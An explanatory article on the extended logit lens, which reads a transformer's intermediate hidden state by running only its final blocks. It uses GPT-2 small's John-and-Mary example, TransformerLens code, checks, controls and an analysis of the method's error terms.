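# Running a Transformer's Final Layers on an Intermediate Hidden State to Read What It Contains

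## Hidden states, layers and the problem of reading them

The extended logit lens is a technique for reading the internal state of a language model. After each layer, a language model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word of its input, and nobody can tell what the numbers stand for just by looking at them. The technique takes one such list from a middle layer, skips most of the remaining layers, and runs only the last few. This produces a ranking of words, as an ordinary run does, and the researcher treats the top words as a clue to what the list contained. An older and far more common method, the logit lens, skips all the remaining layers. Researchers have tested the extended version directly only a handful of times, so much of the case for trusting or distrusting it comes from what they know about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language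 models.

### From a prompt to a prediction

TransformerLens is a software library that exposes the internals of language models. Its tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo* gives GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text here becomes 17 tokens: fifteen words, a comma, and a marker that the tutorial places at the front. Some words take several tokens; *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". A lookup table, the embedding, then turns each token into a vector. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers; Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings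 from a Language Model* prints both figures from the model. The model also adds a vector for the token's position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of L blocks (12 in GPT-2 small). A block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and neither replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. With h_l for the vector at one token position after l blocks, and F for everything a block adds, the rule is:

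h_(l+1) = h_l + F_(l+1)(h_l)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. They describe it as a communication channel between layers, and it does no computing itself. Its value at one position after l blocks is the hidden state h_l. The example has 17 positions with 13 hidden states at each, from h_0 before the first block to h_12 after the last, so a single pass produces 221 vectors to interpret.

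The feed-forward part handles each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. The attention part computes a query from the hidden state at the current position, and a key and a value from the hidden state at every position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then scales and normalises the results to give each position a weight, with the weights summing to one. It adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. It does this several times in parallel with different matrices; GPT-2 small has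 12 of these "heads" per block. Attention is causal, which means a position cannot use later ones, so the final "to" can draw on the whole sentence, whereas the first "John" can draw only on itself, "After" and the opening marker.

F_(l+1)(h_l) is shorthand, because what a block adds at one position also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, through their keys and values. In the example, this matters a great deal. TransformerLens' tutorial takes eight sentences of the same kind and pairs each with a twin that repeats the other name. It then copies one hidden state at a time from a sentence into its twin and checks whether the answer changes. In the early blocks, the information about which name occurs twice is at the second mention of that name. It moves to the last token only around blocks 8 and 9. The hidden state at the final "to" after five blocks, for example, does not yet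 contain the information needed to tell "Mary" from "John", so no readout of that vector alone could supply it.

Each part of a block first normalises its input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; some newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean. This arrangement, called pre-LayerNorm, computes x + f(Norm(x)), where x is the input and f is the attention or feed-forward part. The original transformer instead used post-LayerNorm, which computes Norm(x + f(x)). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that pre-LayerNorm has better-behaved gradients at the start of training, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls it the current standard. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalise each part's output, a design analysed in *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and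 colleagues, 2025).

Pre-LayerNorm is attractive for reading hidden states because it never normalises the residual stream itself. The stream changes only by addition from h_0 to h_L, whereas post-LayerNorm rescales the entire sum at every step. However, Kim and colleagues found that in trained pre-LayerNorm models the variance of the hidden state grows steeply with depth, so an early hidden state is typically a much smaller vector than the last blocks normally receive. Each block normalises this vector before computing on it, which removes the difference in size, but then adds its output to the unnormalised vector, so the difference still affects the sum.

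After the last block comes one final normalisation, and then the unembedding, a matrix W_U that turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits:

logits = Norm(h_L) W_U

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, " Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. The next most likely tokens are " the" at 15.38 (4.7%) and " John" at 15.35 (4.5%), so a logit 2.7 higher makes a token about fifteen times as likely. The model makes a prediction at every position, such as after "After" and after "After John", but only the last prediction matters for continuing the text.

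### The logit lens

Since h_3 or h_7 is a vector of the same length as h_12, nothing prevents anyone from applying the last step early:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Kao, Wu and colleagues had described a close precursor a few months earlier in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). They applied the output layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to each of its hidden layers and recovered the input sentence. The result with GPT-2, which predicts the next token instead of restoring the present one, was different and more surprising.

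Any comparison between such a readout and the model's real output needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses these:

- Token rank is a token's place when all the vocabulary is sorted by score: in the example " Mary" has rank 1 and " John" rank 3 (some software counts from 0).
- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, with zero for a perfect match: if the model puts 70% on " Mary" and 30% on everything else, and a readout splits the two evenly, the divergence is about 0.12 bits.
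- Perplexity is the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the tokens that really come next: if " Mary" is the next token, 70% makes 1/0.70, or about 1.4.

nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, with 48 blocks and vectors of 1,600 numbers, over a passage from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. Partway through the word "autoregressive", for instance, the readout first completed "aut" to "autoreceptor" and only later settled on the right ending. After "model with 175" it offered "million" before the model ended, wrongly, on a comma. By rank, the model's eventual first choice was in most cases already near the top by the middle layers. The KL divergence from the final output fell fairly smoothly with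 depth, apart from one big jump at the first block.

That jump led nostalgebraist to propose that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and works on predictions from then on. An addendum to the post softens this claim, because the jump is smaller when measured against the input instead of the output, and the input token often still ranks in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. One test sentence called for repeating the word "plasma". The readout ranked "plasma" first only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried some trace of the word throughout in order to copy it. The lens may therefore miss information that the hidden state contains.

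On the sentence about John and Mary, the prediction develops less gradually. TransformerLens' tutorial tracks how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one, averaged over its eight sentences. (It scales every hidden state by the factor that belongs to the last one, which departs slightly from the formula above.) The first seven blocks show no useful preference. Nearly all of the gap appears in the attention part of block 10. The attention parts of blocks 11 and 12 then reduce it, so later blocks do not always sharpen a guess. The final gap is 3.55, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

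A middle-layer readout can show an ingredient of the answer rather than a draft of it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 medium a question about the capital of Poland. The readouts showed nothing relevant for the first several layers, then "Poland" rose to the top. At the layer they number 19, the feed-forward part turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", so they interpreted "Poland" as an input to that step and not a candidate for the next word. Adding the same feed-forward output to an unrelated text in which "China" was on top brought up "Beijing", which supports this interpretation.

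Without such an intervention, a readable word proves little. Lincroft and colleagues warn that the lens shows what information a hidden state contains, which may not be what the model uses or will say. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) report a clear example from Gemma-3-4B in *MicroLens*. They asked the model for the capital of the state or country containing a given city, and read its hidden states with a relative of the logit lens. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the position where the answer comes. Swapping it at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position.

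The readout can also reflect the unembedding more than the hidden state. Northeastern University's course notes *Week 1* discuss the finding that a model translating from French to Chinese passes through English words in its middle layers. The model may pivot through English, or W_U, which was trained on mostly English text, may map almost any vector to English tokens. Ranks have a similar weakness. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, reports that on 60 prompts the logit lens gave GPT-2 small's own top token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. Part of this apparent success came from a constant bias that favours common tokens. When the bias was subtracted, the median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910.

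### Why it works at all, and what it leaves out

nostalgebraist pointed out that the lens could easily have failed. Imagine a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the whole vector in some arbitrary way and then works in the rotated coordinates. The rotations would destroy no information and the final output would be identical. Yet W_U fits only the coordinates of the last layer, so every earlier readout would be gibberish. (One rotation shared by the entire model would be harmless. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, provided every matrix that touches it rotates along, and W_U is one of those matrices.)

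The post gives two reasons why real models do not end up like this. The first is the residual connection. A block that adds nothing leaves its input unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same by default, while a block that applied a rotation R would have to learn to add Rh_l − h_l, a large and pointless update. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Very roughly, one change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1/4 add 4 × 1/16, or 1/4, so training favours many small steps over one big one. These reasons make it plausible that the layers share a basis and that hidden states move gradually towards the output, but they guarantee neither, and nostalgebraist conceded that they are hard to reconcile with the abrupt change at the first block. Training also never optimises W_U to decode a middle layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026)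 gives that as the reason why early readouts can be poorly calibrated, and limits its own analysis to the last ten layers.

Even with a perfectly shared basis, something would be missing. Applying the update rule again and again gives the last hidden state in terms of any earlier one:

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1)(h_l) + F_(l+2)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_L(h_(L−1))

The logit lens keeps the first term and sets all the others to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later blocks' average contribution across texts is far from zero, the final normalisation and W_U have adapted to vectors that include it, and h_l alone is unlike anything they received in training. In the John and Mary sentence, a readout at h_7 drops everything that blocks 8 to 12 would add, including the attention output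 in block 10 that is mostly responsible for the choice of "Mary".

The option left is to run only some of the remaining blocks. Running all of them in their original context doesn't help, because it returns the model's ordinary 70% for "Mary", whichever layer the hidden state came from. In 2021, after the plain lens had failed on a family of models called GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried running only the last block, though the formula gives no reason to run exactly one.

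## How the method works, step by step

The extended logit lens has three settings: the token position t to read, the source layer l that supplies the hidden state, and the number k of final blocks to run. In nostalgebraist's version, k = 1, but the procedure is the same for any k.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt as usual and store the residual stream after every block. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, each stored layer is a table H_l with n rows and d columns, and row t is the hidden state h_l at position t.
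2. Choose t, l and k, with k no larger than L − l.
3. Feed the stored state into block L−k+1, as if it had just come out of block L−k. The blocks from l+1 to L−k are the skipped blocks.
4. Run the last k blocks in order, each adding its output to the residual stream in the normal way.
5. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding.
6. Sort the logits at position t and read off the top tokens.

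If B_i(X) = X + F_i(X) stands for everything block i does to a table of hidden states, including the addition, the formula is:

ExtendedLens(l, k) = Norm(B_L(… B_(L−k+1)(H_l) …)) W_U

With k = 1, this reduces to Norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)) W_U, which is how Belrose and colleagues write it. They use a single vector h_l in place of the table H_l, so their formula doesn't show which vectors to use at the other positions. That choice matters because F_L includes attention, and what attention adds at position t depends on those vectors.

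In pseudocode:

```
H = run_and_store(prompt)          # H[l] is the table after l blocks
G = H[l]
for i from L-k+1 to L:
    G = block[i](G)                # includes the residual addition
logits = final_norm(G[t]) @ W_U
print the tokens with the highest logits
```

The method needs no training because it uses only the model's own weights. A hidden state can skip to a later block because all the blocks have inputs and outputs of the same shape. Modular's *Transformer block* describes GPT-2 as a stack of 12 blocks with the same design but separate weights, so block 11 can take the output of block 6 as its input, although the values may differ from those block 11 was trained on.

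Some models apply an extra operation between blocks, and the readout should apply it too. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, use the method on Huginn-3.5B, which has two dedicated output blocks. They normalise the hidden state both before and after those blocks because Huginn's own code does. GPT-2 has no extra normalisation between blocks.

### An example on GPT-2 small

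Take the sentence about John and Mary again, with its 17 tokens, and read the final "to" with l = 6 and k = 2. Blocks 1 to 6 have run normally, the readout skips blocks 7 to 10, and blocks 11 and 12 run on the stored state:

g_1 = h_6 + F_11(h_6)

g_2 = g_1 + F_12(g_1)

logits = Norm(g_2) W_U

In an ordinary run, block 11 receives h_10, which is h_6 plus the outputs of blocks 7 to 10. Skipping those blocks removes their four outputs from the sum and also changes what blocks 11 and 12 compute, because they get inputs they would not normally get. The plain logit lens at the same layer leaves out six outputs but never runs a block on an unusual input, so it isn't obvious in advance which readout will be closer to the model's real output.

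TransformerLens has an argument for exactly this, start_at_layer, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents. With it, the model accepts a residual stream in place of text and begins at the given block:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)   # tokens: [1, 17]
H6  = cache["blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"]         # [1, 17, 768]
out = model(H6, start_at_layer=10)             # [1, 17, 50257]
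top = out[0, 16].topk(10)                      # ten best tokens at "to"
```

The first number in each shape is the batch size, here one prompt. The software counts blocks and positions from 0, so its block 10 is block 11 in the numbering used here, and the final "to" is at its position 16. The entry "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre" is the residual stream just before the seventh block, or h_6. Negative values count from the end, so −1 runs only the final block and the unembedding, and −2 does the same as 10.

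The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* cuts the list of blocks at start_at_layer and runs the rest. A value of 12 leaves an empty list, which gives the logit lens. In a loop over k, the number of final blocks to run, start_at_layer should be 12 − k rather than −k. When k is 0, −k is also 0, so the software runs all twelve blocks on h_6 instead of none.

The start_at_layer argument may not be around for long. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, introduced a new interface, TransformerBridge, and announced plans to remove the old one in the next major version. The new interface covers many more models because it wraps each model's Hugging Face implementation instead of rewriting it. But this means Hugging Face's code controls the loop over blocks, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists start_at_layer as not implemented,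 and passing it raises an error.

Hooks still work in both interfaces. A hook is a small function that the software calls at a chosen point of the run and that can change the numbers there. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, by StefanHex, uses one to overwrite the residual stream at a single position with a vector from another prompt. For the extended logit lens, the vector comes from the same prompt but an earlier layer:

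```
def jump(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 16, :] = H6[:, 16, :]
    return resid

out = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.10.hook_resid_pre", jump)])
```

Here blocks 1 to 10 run as usual, the hook replaces their output at "to" with h_6, and blocks 11 and 12 run on the modified output. The result differs from that of start_at_layer=10, which is equivalent to overwriting all 17 positions.

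### Exact replay

If start_at_layer is 6 in the first piece of code, blocks 7 to 12 run on H_6 and " Mary" gets 18.09 again. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) states more generally that in pre-normalisation transformers, the hidden states of all positions at any one layer fully determine the next-token distribution, however those states came about. The paper is mainly about the keys and values that software stores to speed up text generation, and argues that they add no information because they can be recomputed from the hidden states. StefanHex notes that replacing the residual stream at every position with the one from another prompt is just like running that prompt, because the later blocks have no other source of information.

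An exact replay gives the same prediction from h_0 as from h_11, so it is useless as a readout. To learn about a particular layer, the researcher has to skip blocks or change the context, for instance by moving the state into a different prompt.

At k = 0, the readout depends only on the vector and the unembedding. As k grows, the result depends more on computation in the final blocks, until at k = L − l the readout runs all of the model's remaining blocks. Suppose that in the example "Mary" ranked first with k = 3 but not with k = 2. The extra block is block 10, whose attention part is mostly responsible for choosing "Mary" in an ordinary run. Block 10 would probably have worked out the answer again from information in the stored states, so it would be wrong to conclude that layer 6 already contained it.

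Even a single retained block can change the model's confidence as well as translate the hidden state. In a worked example from the documentation of Tuned Lens, a software package for a related readout, layer 11 (especially its feed-forward part) lowers the model's confidence in the target prediction. With k = 1, a block like that would apply its correction to a middle-layer state, where the confidence may not have built up yet.

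### What attention sees

In an exact replay, the other positions' stored keys and values are identical to freshly computed ones, so either can be used. Once the readout skips blocks, the two differ, and the researcher has to decide what the last blocks' attention can use from the other positions. There are at least three options.

**All positions move up together.** Passing the whole of H_6 with start_at_layer=10 sends the layer-6 states at every position into block 11. Block 11 computes its keys and values from those states, and block 12 runs on block 11's output. The result is exactly what GPT-2 small would predict with blocks 7 to 10 removed, and one pass gives a readout at all 17 positions. Lu and colleagues also run the output blocks on the whole sequence, then look at the last position.

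The readout at one position may include information that attention fetched from other positions, so it does not necessarily show the content of one vector. After six blocks, the information about which name occurs twice is still at the second "John" and has not reached "to". If the readout at "to" favoured "Mary" over "John" because of that information, attention in block 11 or 12 must have fetched it from the second "John". A failure to favour "Mary" would also be ambiguous. The queries and keys both come from states that these blocks do not normally handle, so a head may attend to the wrong place even when the information is there.

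**Only position t changes** in the version with the hook. The other positions keep their normal h_10. One overwrite is enough because attention is causal, so the change cannot affect earlier positions, which go through blocks 11 and 12 as in an ordinary run. At t, the query, key and value come from h_6, while all the earlier keys and values are the usual ones. The readout shows what the model would predict if "to" alone had missed four blocks. Each position needs its own run, but a batch of 17 copies of the prompt, each with a different position overwritten, does them all at once.

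Most of the input to attention is now normal, which is an advantage. But the states at the other positions include the output of the blocks that the readout is supposed to skip. In Zahedi and colleagues' questions about capitals, the state or country was readable at the position of the city's name. Under this option, a late attention head could copy it from there to the last position, and a researcher who saw it in the readout might wrongly believe that the middle-layer vector contained it.

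**The vector goes in alone.** The input is now a sequence of length one, H6[:, 16:17, :], with shape [1, 1, 768]. Anything in the readout that is specific to the prompt must therefore come from this vector. This makes it the cleanest option for finding out what the vector contains, which is what most people want to know.

With only one position, attention can no longer combine information from different positions. Its weights sum to one, so the single weight is always 1, whatever the query and key are. Each head passes on the vector's own value at full strength, and the attention part becomes a fixed linear map of the normalised vector, plus a constant. This is far from normal use, in which, according to TransformerLens, heads often use the first position of a text as a resting position, even in models trained without an opening marker. A head that would usually put most of its weight there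 now puts all of it on the vector, adding an output that it would not produce in the ordinary run.

Running the final layers on a single vector also cannot reveal a word that the model has yet to copy from an earlier position. In a tutorial, StefanHex gives GPT-2 the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which should continue with "Hart", and swaps hidden states between this text and variants with other names. After layer 7, changing the first name at earlier positions no longer affects the answer, which StefanHex interprets as a sign that the model has already determined that it needs to copy the last name. Yet the last name mostly reaches the final position around layer 10. Between those layers, the vector at the final position seems to contain something like an instruction to fetch "Hart", but not the name itself. If the last blocks run on that vector alone, there are no earlier positions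 to fetch the name from. If they run with the full context, they might well produce "Hart". That would be a real fact about the vector, but a researcher would likely take it to mean that the vector already contains the name.

None of the three is right for every purpose, and running more than one takes little compute. A word that comes up both with the vector alone and in context is the most likely to be in the vector. A word that appears only in context may be the result of a lookup or have nothing to do with the vector. The controls below can help tell these apart.

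### Checks

Two settings have known answers, so they can catch mistakes in the code.

With k = 0, the result must equal a separately computed logit lens, Norm(h_l) W_U. All three options must agree in this case because no attention runs. The middle-layer figures in TransformerLens' tutorial will not match a readout that normalises each state by its own size, because they use the last state's scaling factor.

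With k = L − l, the readout skips no layers and must equal the model's ordinary output, up to rounding. For h_6, this means that k = 6 must give 18.09 for " Mary". This check helps catch errors in counting layers. For example, "blocks.6.hook_resid_post" is the stream after the seventh block. Someone who mistakes it for h_6 and starts at layer 6 will run that block twice and get a different answer. The check applies to the first two options but not to the lone vector, which is run without its context and so need not reproduce the output. The exception is the first position of the text, which has nothing before it to attend to, so all three options must agree there for every k.

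If a researcher fixes k = 2 and plots the readout against the source layer, the curve must match the model's output at l = 10, because running the final two blocks on h_10 exactly replays the model's own computation. Only the ten source layers from h_0 to h_9 provide evidence about the method. Extending the plot to h_11 or h_12 makes no sense, because these states have already been through one or both of the final blocks and would go through them again.

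According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the library's old interface rewrites the weights on loading, for example by folding part of each normalisation into the next matrix and centring the unembedding. The new interface leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the rewriting. The rewriting changes the logits and hidden states but not the probabilities, so both sides of a comparison between the interfaces should use the same setting. If prompts of different lengths are padded on the left, the user has to pass the attention mask by hand when starting at a later layer.

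### Controls

The checks show that the code works correctly, but the words in the readout may still have nothing to do with the hidden state. The last blocks and the unembedding turn any vector into a ranking of 50,257 tokens, and some tokens rank high for almost any input.

There is good evidence that such a readout can favour certain words regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged a readout's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the last block retained, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence for most layers, where an unbiased readout would score zero. A researcher who looks at a single prompt could easily read meaning into the favoured words.

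The remedy is to feed in vectors that lack the content in question and see what comes out.

An average state is the mean of h_l over many texts. It keeps what middle-layer states have in common and cancels most of what is particular to each, so the words it produces are roughly the default output for that layer and that k. The average should leave out the beginning-of-sequence token, whose state is atypical because the token serves as an attention sink. The mean is shorter than the states that went into it because differences in direction cancel. Scaling it up to their usual length keeps the last blocks from having more influence over the sum than they normally would.

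A state from an unrelated prompt, such as the one at the last position of the Alex Hart text, is a more realistic test because the model actually produced it at that layer. If "Mary" ranks about as high with this state as with the original state, the readout has not found "Mary" in the original. The test needs several unrelated prompts, because any one of them may happen to give "Mary" a high rank.

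A random vector with the same norm as h_l is the crudest of these controls. It shows which words the last blocks produce from an input that carries no information. Belrose and colleagues point out that trained hidden states often have a few dimensions with very high variance, whereas a random vector spreads its norm evenly across dimensions. Filler words that don't appear with a random vector could therefore still appear with every real state, so their absence here means less than their absence with the other two controls.

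When the readout includes context, the control vector should replace the original vector at position t, with everything else unchanged. Words that still appear came from the other positions or from what the blocks tend to output regardless of input, while words that disappear depended on the original vector, which either contained them or caused the blocks to look them up in the context. Running the original vector alone helps to separate these last two cases, since a lookup cannot succeed without the context.

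A sharper test for the John and Mary sentence is to run the twin sentence that repeats "Mary" instead of "John". If the readout has picked up the right information, its preference should switch from "Mary" to "John", whereas a constant bias towards one name would not change. With the vector alone at layer 6, no reliable switch should occur, because the information has not yet reached "to". A reliable switch there would be a reason to suspect a bug in the code or an unnoticed difference between the two sentences.

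Results are easier to compare as ranks or logits relative to a control than as lists of top words. Lu and colleagues plot the rank of an unrelated token, "the", next to the ranks of the answers they are looking for. Subtracting the average state's logits from the real state's logits removes the default preference for every token at once. This subtraction is only approximate when k is above 0, because the last blocks are nonlinear and their default output can change with the vector they receive.

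## What the method assumes about layers

Skipping blocks removes their updates and gives the last blocks an unusual input. The difference between the model's real final state and the vector the extended logit lens computes shows how much error each change introduces.

### The error in two parts

With k = 1, the real final state is the hidden state plus all the remaining updates:

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1)(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−2)) + F_L(h_(L−1))

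The extended logit lens computes:

g = h_l + F_L(h_l)

The starting vector h_l cancels, which leaves:

h_L − g = [F_(l+1)(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−2))] + [F_L(h_(L−1)) − F_L(h_l)]

The first bracket contains the updates of the skipped blocks. The second is the change in the last block's update caused by giving that block h_l instead of h_(L−1).

With more retained blocks, each of them contributes a difference of its own. For GPT-2 small with l = 6 and k = 2, where g_1 and g_2 are the readout's vectors after blocks 11 and 12, the error is:

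h_12 − g_2 = [F_7(h_6) + F_8(h_7) + F_9(h_8) + F_10(h_9)] + [F_11(h_10) − F_11(h_6)] + [F_12(h_11) − F_12(g_1)]

The input to block 12 lacks four updates and includes an altered version of the update from block 11.

The plain logit lens's error comes only from missing updates, including the last block's update, F_L(h_(L−1)). Running the last block on h_l replaces that part of the error with F_L(h_(L−1)) − F_L(h_l), which is not always smaller. Suppose the block's real update is (0, 3). If its response to h_l is (0, 2), the error shrinks from length 3 to length 1. If the response is (3, 0), the error becomes (−3, 3), with a length of about 4.2, and the readout would have been closer to the model's output without the block, other things being equal. The errors from missing and altered updates can also cancel, so a readout can match the model's output by luck.

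In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much skipping a single block in Llama 3.1 70B changes each later block's update, relative to that update's normal size. The change was much smaller when the skipped block was in the second half of the model. This is encouraging for late source layers, though the extended logit lens usually skips many blocks at once.

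A large error in the vector can leave the readout unchanged, because the final normalisation removes overall length. If g points the same way as h_L but is half as long, the logits are the same. A small error can change the readout more if it lies in the direction that separates " Mary" from " John". Zero error doesn't prove that the readout is good, since an exact replay also has zero error.

### Skipped updates that average near zero

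If the skipped updates varied randomly from text to text and averaged zero, leaving them out would add noise without favouring any word. If they have a large average, leaving them out shifts every readout in the same direction. The bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B with the last block retained is consistent with such a shift, although altered updates could also cause it. By comparison, Belrose and colleagues reported a bias of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large.

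Blocks can also remove information. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each block's update and the vector it was added to. A positive value means that the update strengthens what is already there, and a negative value means that it erases some of it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the earliest updates mostly strengthened the stream, the other updates in the first half mostly erased parts of it, and the similarity abruptly became positive again around the middle. A state from the first half probably still contains material that the last blocks rarely receive, because the skipped blocks normally erase it first. The measure is coarse, because a block that erases one feature and writes another shows up only as erasing.

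### A shared basis

The last blocks can process h_l correctly only if its directions mean roughly what they mean in h_(L−k), which the architecture doesn't guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. If layer 6 stored "the repeated name is John" along one direction and layer 10 stored it along another, block 11 would process the layer-6 version as if it represented something else.

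One reason to expect the method to work is that h_(L−k) is a sum that includes h_l, so the last blocks have always received middle-layer content, mixed with later content. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) go further in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposing that a transformer implicitly works in a single linear space whose coordinates are the items of its vocabulary. They projected the weights of GPT-2 medium into this space and found readable groups of words. They also used the space to carry representations from a film-review classifier into a second model that had only general training. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy without further training, where guessing would get about 50%. This suggests that the models' spaces overlap, but the other 70% of cases show that the match is unreliable. The presence of h_l in the sum also doesn't guarantee that the last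 blocks can interpret it alone, since blocks are nonlinear and may respond to h_l quite differently from how they respond to the sum.

Belrose and colleagues looked for drift between layers by comparing covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a layer's hidden states records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. For two such matrices A and B, they computed

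similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The measure ignores overall size. It is 1 if two layers vary in the same pattern, and 0 if, say, one varies only along coordinate 1 and the other only along coordinate 2. In Pythia 12B, once they had removed two extreme dimensions, the similarity fell smoothly as the number of layers between the two states grew.

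This does not prove that the basis changes, because two layers could use the same directions but contain different information. A more direct test used the tuned lens, which replaces all remaining blocks with a trained map for each layer, and applied one layer's map to another layer. The loss rose only modestly for nearby layers. It rose more where the covariance matrices differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase in loss and the similarity of the matrices. So in this model, a readout fitted to one layer still works fairly well a few layers away but gets worse at greater distances.

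Belrose and colleagues also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is a good reason to keep at least one block. The plain logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from before that change, while the extended version first runs the vector through the model's last block, which can make it. Drift is also a reason to use a larger k, because the hidden state then skips fewer layers, but each extra block could also compute something new.

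### Vector length

The scale of a hidden state matters as well as its direction, because each block adds its update to the state and the sum depends on the size of both. The update itself depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that this is because blocks in pre-norm models receive normalised inputs. Dar and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis on the ground that it changes magnitudes but not the direction of the update.

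A model with two tokens, A and B, is enough to show this. Its hidden states have two coordinates, which are the scores of A and B. The last block divides its input by the root mean square of the coordinates, then adds 4 times the first normalised coordinate to coordinate 2. Take a late state (20, 10) and an early state (2, 1), which points the same way but is a tenth as long:

| | Late state | Early state |
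|---|---|---|
| Input | (20, 10) | (2, 1) |
| Root mean square | 15.81 | 1.58 |
| First coordinate after normalising | 1.265 | 1.265 |
| Amount added to coordinate 2 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Output | (20, 15.06) | (2, 6.06) |
| Top token | A | B |

The block adds the same amount to both states, which moderately corrects the late state but overwhelms the early one. The final normalisation divides both coordinates by the same number, so it cannot restore their original order. The plain logit lens would correctly give A for both states, so here the extra block makes the early state's answer wrong.

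For states pointing in this direction, the readout switches to B once the vector is less than about half as long as the late state. Real hidden states can differ in length by much more than that. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that they often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Growth is slower between middle layers. In the largest GPT-2, it averages about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly a factor of 4.9 in total. In the two-token model, dividing the late state by 4.9 gives (4.08, 2.04), which becomes (4.08, 7.10) and reads B. Ten layers of growth at the same rate make a factor of only 1.55, and dividing by that gives (12.90, 6.45), which becomes (12.90, 11.51) and reads A. Growth of this size is clearly enough to matter, but how much it affects a real model's readout depends on how large the model's last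 updates are and where they point.

Csordás and colleagues explain why the stream grows. At the start of training, every attention and feed-forward part produces outputs of the same expected length, because its input is normalised, and these outputs accumulate. Later blocks therefore have less and less influence on the direction of the sum. Larger weights could compensate, but weight decay discourages them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of an update relative to the stream dropped around the middle of the model, then rose again in the last few blocks, which the extended logit lens keeps. Their updates are fairly large even relative to a full-length stream, and would be larger still relative to a short middle-layer state.

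The learned scales of the normalisation layers, called gains, also change with depth. Srivastava and Kanan found that they grow and change direction from layer to layer in 16 models from nine families. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains before the feed-forward parts turn through about 143 degrees. Around 99% of the dimensions follow the same rising path, and the remaining 1% or so produce the turn. A late block therefore amplifies its normalised input more than a middle block does, and weights a few dimensions quite differently.

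Some models avoid most of the growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) tested a design that controls how each update enters the residual stream. In one model with this design, the stream's norm was about 120 times smaller than in the ordinary version.

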